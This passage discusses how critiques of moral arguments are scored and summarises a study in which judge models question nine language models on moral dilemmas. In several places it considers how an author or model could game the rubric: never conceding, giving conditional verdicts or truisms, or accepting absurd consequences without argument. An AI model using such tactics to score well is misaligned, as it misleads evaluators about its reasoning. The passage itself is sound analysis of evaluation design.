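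Bullet-biting could also help the author. Cooper and colleagues note that if a utilitarian openly addresses the theory's counterintuitive results, a critique that merely repeats them becomes weak. That is fair if the utilitarian has answered the objection. But the raters also give little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that the author obviously already knew about it, and they sometimes disagreed about when this applies. An author might get some of that protection by listing the absurd consequences and accepting them without an argument.

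### Questioning the author

Follow-up questions are a natural way to find out whether an author has an argument. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put nine language models through such questioning on 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer:

1. The model gives a verdict and its reasons.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to a rule, and adapts the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma.
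3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient support.

The judges also score whether the model keeps to its position, but Henselmans and colleagues leave this out of the quality score. They point out that changing one's mind can be the right response to a new consideration. If stability counted toward quality, a model could raise its score by never conceding anything.

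The models hedged often but rarely contradicted themselves. Only 2.1 percent of the defenses received the lowest mark for stability, which means the model contradicted or abandoned its original argument. Models more often qualified a claim after a question challenged it. Defenses that scored low for support used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50 percent more often than the others, although they were about as long as the high-scoring ones. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two-thirds of all failures. Claude was also one of the two judges, though the other judge rated its defenses about as harshly. Llama often failed to follow the required answer format.

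This method penalizes authors who hedge by making a claim and then weakening it under questioning. That includes Shackel's retreat from an exciting doctrine to a dull one, at least if the retreat happens during the conversation. A model that gives a conditional verdict from the start avoids this penalty because it never made a stronger claim. A truism could also score well, because its author can answer most challenges without changing it, unless the judges notice that it doesn't support a verdict on the dilemma.

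A bullet-biter who accepted every implication would probably be marked as stable, and could lose points only if the judges found the accepted claims unreasonable to believe, which would depend on their own intuitions. Stubbornness doesn't directly raise the quality score, though stable defenses also tended to score higher for support. The same judge gave both marks, so part of that correlation may come from the judge's general impression of the answer.

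Henselmans and colleagues say that their rubric cannot distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. They searched the defenses for phrases that signal a concession, such as "you're right", but almost no defenses contained one. They suggest testing models in conversations with the people affected by a decision, who can accept or reject a concession. This would give the assessor a standard that the model didn't write. But people can accept a bad concession because it suits them, and the people a population policy would bring into existence can't take part.
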